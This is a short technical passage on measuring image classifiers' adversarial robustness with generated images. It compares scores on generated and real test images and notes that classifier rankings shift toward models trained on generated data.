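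Generated images are only a rough substitute for real ones. Li and colleagues also computed the score on 500 real test images, and it was lower than on generated images for 15 of the 17 classifiers and the same for the other two. The difference was clearer under AutoAttack, where accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 5 to 14 points higher on the generated images than on RobustBench's real ones. Generated images were apparently easier to classify robustly, perhaps because a generator produces typical examples more often than unusual ones.

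The ranking of the classifiers also changed. The best classifier on real images was trained on extra photographs, but the top four on generated images were all trained on generated images. Using a generator to compare classifiers may therefore favour those trained on similar images. Sehwag and colleagues' bound on the gap between generated and real images can't be used to correct for any such bias, because it is too hard to compute.
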